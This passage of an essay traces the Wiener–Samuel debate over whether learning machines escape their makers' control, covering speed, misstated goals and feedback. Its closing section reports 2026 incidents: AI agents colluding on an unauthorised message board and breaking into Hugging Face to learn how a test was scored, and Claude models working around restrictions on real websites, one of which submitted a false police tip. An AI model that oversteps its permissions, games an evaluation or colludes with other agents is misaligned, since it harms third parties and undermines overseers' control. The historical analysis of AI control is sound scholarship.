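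A machine can outplay every one of its teachers by taking a vote among them, without Ashby's random source or any selection by results. But a vote can only produce a move that at least one teacher already favours. To find a good idea that all of them would reject, a machine needs something like Ashby's trials, which keep any idea that wins, even if it looks foolish.

AlphaZero appears to have found such ideas, and people can learn some of them. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns in its network that helped determine its moves. They kept those that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that a weaker version of the program could learn. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and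 tried new positions, on which all four did better. The group was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice. The result still bears directly on Ashby's question, because the grandmasters could not calculate as fast as AlphaZero, so whatever they learned from it had to be usable by players who look ahead only as far as humans can.

By late 2026 AI had also proved results that mathematicians had not. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent only to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2, so the AI's makers could not have supplied the result in advance.

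## Wiener and Samuel on whether a machine can escape its maker's control

Ashby argued only that a machine could have better judgement than its designer. Norbert Wiener thought such a machine might also be hard to control, and in 1960 he offered checkers programs as evidence. Arthur Samuel, who had written the program Wiener relied on, replied that machines have no will and that nothing comes out of them that people have not put in.

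In the revised 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener praised Ashby's idea of a random mechanism that finds its own purpose by learning as one of the great philosophical contributions of the day, and expected it to be useful in automation. He also drew the same comparison with natural selection that Ashby had drawn for the homeostat. He cited Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952), not the chess paper, and his 1960 article does not mention Ashby.

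### Wiener's case from checkers

That article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), appeared in Science in May and grew out of a lecture Wiener had given in Chicago the previous December. He began by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in at any time and change what it does. People had used this reasoning to dismiss the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in the 1860s that machines might take control of mankind.

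He compared two kinds of game-playing machine. One gives fixed weights to factors such as mobility and the number of pieces, so a trick that beats it once will beat it again. The other periodically calculates which weights fit the games it won better than the games it lost, then plays with those weights, so old tricks may fail. The second machine is closer to Ashby's chess-player than to Samuel's program, which learned mainly by checking its valuations against its own look-ahead.

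Wiener was right, however, that a checkers machine had come to outplay the person who programmed it. He reported that it was markedly the better player after ten to twenty hours of play. He thought such machines showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights behind their strategy, and concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

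The checkers results alone do not establish that a machine can escape its maker's control. Samuel could not control how a game ended, but he could still stop it, change the program's weights or erase the program. Wiener therefore needed further premises, which were that machines are fast and that goals are difficult to state.

### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to act, and could even take years or generations. He thought the human brain would remain superior at some level for a long time, but a fast and precise machine can finish a task before people understand how it is doing it, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

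Wiener regarded human control as a form of feedback. People observe what a machine is doing, compare it with what they want, and correct it. If they observe it too late, they cannot correct it in time, just as good brakes do not help a driver who sees the wall too late. He also compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, people may be able to turn a machine off but not know when to do so. Learning makes this worse because the designer can no longer see many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

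Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Suppose the factory makes 40,000 more bottles a day than it can sell. An owner who checks every 26 weeks will find about 7.3 million surplus bottles, while one who checks every week will find 280,000. But if the factory becomes 26 times as fast, the weekly check will also find 7.3 million. As the factory speeds up, the owner has to check more often to keep the same degree of control.

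An owner could avoid this by programming the factory to stop when the warehouse is full, which works if someone foresees that unsold stock will be the problem. Requiring a person to approve each decision is a more general safeguard, but it slows the machine to human speed and removes much of the reason for building it. Burck reported a similar worry in 1964 from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Burck thought their warnings one-sided, but accepted that they had a point and noted that military experts were already studying the problem.

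### Badly stated goals

Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Their designers could not train them on real wars, because fighting enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too quickly for old experience to apply. They would have to use a war game instead. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

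Better learning does not solve this problem, because a machine that learns more will find better ways to score points, including ways that sacrifice whatever the designers forgot to count. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of Samuel's piece count, the machine would play give-away checkers, a harmless mistake that the programmer would notice within a few games. In the war Wiener imagined, there might be no chance to correct such a mistake.

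Wiener also used stories about magic, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants a man's wish exactly as he stated it. The man wishes for £200, and soon learns that his son has died in an accident at the factory that employed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener had cited such fables more than a decade earlier, in a 1949 essay for The New York Times, which never printed it, and predicted that machines would do what people asked and not what they should have asked.

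In 1960 Wiener connected the problem of goals with that of speed. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interrupt, he wrote, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". People can live with a badly stated goal if they notice the results in time and restate it, but the same mistake is much more serious when the machine acts quickly and irreversibly.

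Wiener's third argument drew on slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help them but completely subservient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both. A clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. He argued that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines became more capable.

Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves is weaker than his arguments about speed and goals. An enslaved person has interests that conflict with the master's, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program has any. But part of the argument holds even if the machine has no such interests. To benefit from an assistant's superior judgement, people have to let it do things they would not have chosen themselves. They then find it harder to tell a brilliant decision from a bad one, because both look wrong to them at first.

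### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in Science in September 1960. He worked for IBM, which had a commercial interest in calming the public. Freethink's article reproduces a newspaper report from that year in which the company's experts assured people that electronic brains would not take over. But Samuel also knew the checkers program better than anyone.

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have are either those its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

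Wiener had partly invited the remark about the genie by mentioning the one in the *Arabian Nights*, which vows to kill the fisherman who frees it and so clearly has a will of its own. But he told these stories mainly to show that magic grants wishes literally. Neither the monkey's paw nor the bottle factory acts out of malice.

Subsidiary intentions are a bigger difficulty for Samuel. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to maximise the output of bottles, and the machine finds that it can make more by spending the wage money on glass. The programmer never wanted this and would have forbidden it if asked, but the machine's plan still counts as derived from the programmer's intention under Samuel's definition. His position is consistent, but it doesn't reassure the workers, who are worried because their wages were stopped without anyone intending it.

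Not everyone thought his final alternative absurd. Burck reported that Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon considered people exactly as determinate as computers, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them after that. If so, nothing comes out of people that has not gone in, but nobody concludes from this that parents can control their adult children.

### What "put in" can mean

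Samuel's slogan can mean at least three things, and his program bears on each differently.

It may mean that the program and its inputs determine what the machine does. This was true of the checkers program, and losing to it gave Samuel no reason to think otherwise. It would also be true of Ashby's chess-player if the clicks of the Geiger counter count as inputs. But the inputs include every move that opponents have made against the machine, so much of the input does not come from the programmer. And people may be unable to control a machine even if its program and inputs determine what it does, just as they cannot stop a storm even if the weather follows fixed laws.

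The slogan may instead mean that the designer can foresee what the machine will do. The checkers program refuted this in practice. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble defeating it. The argument is sound as long as the program is imperfect, because a player who knew exactly how it would answer every move could look for a series of moves that made it lose.

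Learning makes a program's valuations uncertain, in addition to the surprises that come from look-ahead. Samuel knew how his program would adjust its weights, but he could not predict the final weights, or therefore which positions the program would rate highly.

Finally, the slogan may mean that the designer chose the machine's aims, and in this sense Samuel was largely right. He decided that the program should win and that having more pieces was good, and the program could not change either decision. Whatever it learned about other features only served the aims he had set.

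Wiener's warning about control requires only that designers cannot foresee in time what their machines will do. His warning about goals assumes that designers choose the goals, and the danger is that they choose badly. Neither warning depends on a machine having a will, so Samuel could be right that machines have none without having answered Wiener.

Samuel did have a good answer to Wiener's more dramatic language. "The dominance of the machine" and the comparison with slaves suggest a struggle between two parties with conflicting wishes, and nothing in checkers supported that. Wiener himself had made Samuel's point in a 1952 paper, which Samuel quoted many years later. He wrote that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", to which machines gave material form, and not from any independent will.

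### Later positions

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener named Samuel as the author of the checkers program and returned to the slogan. He conceded that the machine's unexpected intelligence had in one sense been built into it, but denied that its designer must therefore have foreseen it. He also reported that Samuel had learned to beat the program after further instruction and practice. Burck wrote in the same year that the program consistently beat Samuel, perhaps because Samuel had improved it in the meantime. Wiener thought it was enough that the machine had learned to win and had once done so regularly.

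Wiener connected Samuel's defeats by his own program with a religious puzzle. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom God created. An all-powerful creator could hardly play a real game against a creature, because the outcome would never be in doubt. But a programmer has limited power, and Samuel's defeats showed that a programmer can lose to his own creation.

In the book, Wiener also thought that this kind of learning required an objective test of success, and that a learning machine could take over any task that had one. Checkers has such a test because players can always tell whether they have won, even when they are unsure how to win. In the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, the Queen keeps changing the rules, so there is nothing to learn. Wiener expected people to turn war and business into games with definite rules so that machines could play them.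 This explains why badly stated goals worried him, since a designer who needs a test may settle for a poor one.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce technological unemployment. Two years later he told Burck that machines would one day modify their own rules, program one another and even design more powerful machines. He argued that people would stay in control because machines could do none of this until people had improved their own understanding and shown them how. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but put the chance of building one at about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

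Ashby's argument shows the weak point here, which is that a designer needs to understand the learning procedure but does not need to know what the machine will learn from it. A better understanding of how machines learn therefore does not automatically bring an equal understanding of what they have learned. AlphaZero's designers, for example, built a chess player whose ideas even grandmasters had to study.

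Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on Wiener's 1952 paper. He approved of the paper, which had found no great harm in computers, but thought Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Wiener died in 1964, and Samuel regretted that he had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

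This was a reasonable judgement on the years up to 1981. No machine had taken control of anything, and people used computers mainly to store and process information. But few machines of the time met Wiener's conditions, which were that they learned for themselves and acted faster than people could follow in matters of great importance. Samuel also explained that Wiener had been calm at first partly because he believed computers would always be far simpler than brains. He then described how quickly that gap was closing, with manufacturers promising a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. If that belief had kept Wiener calm, the growing complexity of computers was a reason for him to become concerned.

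### AI agents in 2026

By 2026 developers were using AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

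This resembles Wiener's war game. The developers wanted to measure the agents' skill, and the agents sought information about the score in ways the developers had not intended. Samuel could reply that people had set the test and that the interest in scoring was a subsidiary aim derived from it. METR's findings neither prove him wrong nor show that the agents had wills of their own. But Samuel wrote the rules by which his checkers program derived its subsidiary aims. Nobody writes such rules for a modern AI model, which acquires most of its behaviour in training. OpenAI did not intend the break-in in any ordinary sense of the word.

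Anthropic reported different cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

In one case a model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. The police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) in The Business Times. The harm was slight, since the site had marked the tip as spam, but this is the kind of delay Wiener had in mind. Anthropic could have stopped the model at any moment if it had known about the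 problem. The case also partly supports Samuel's view that people remain in charge, because Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and nothing in its report suggests that the models could prevent this.
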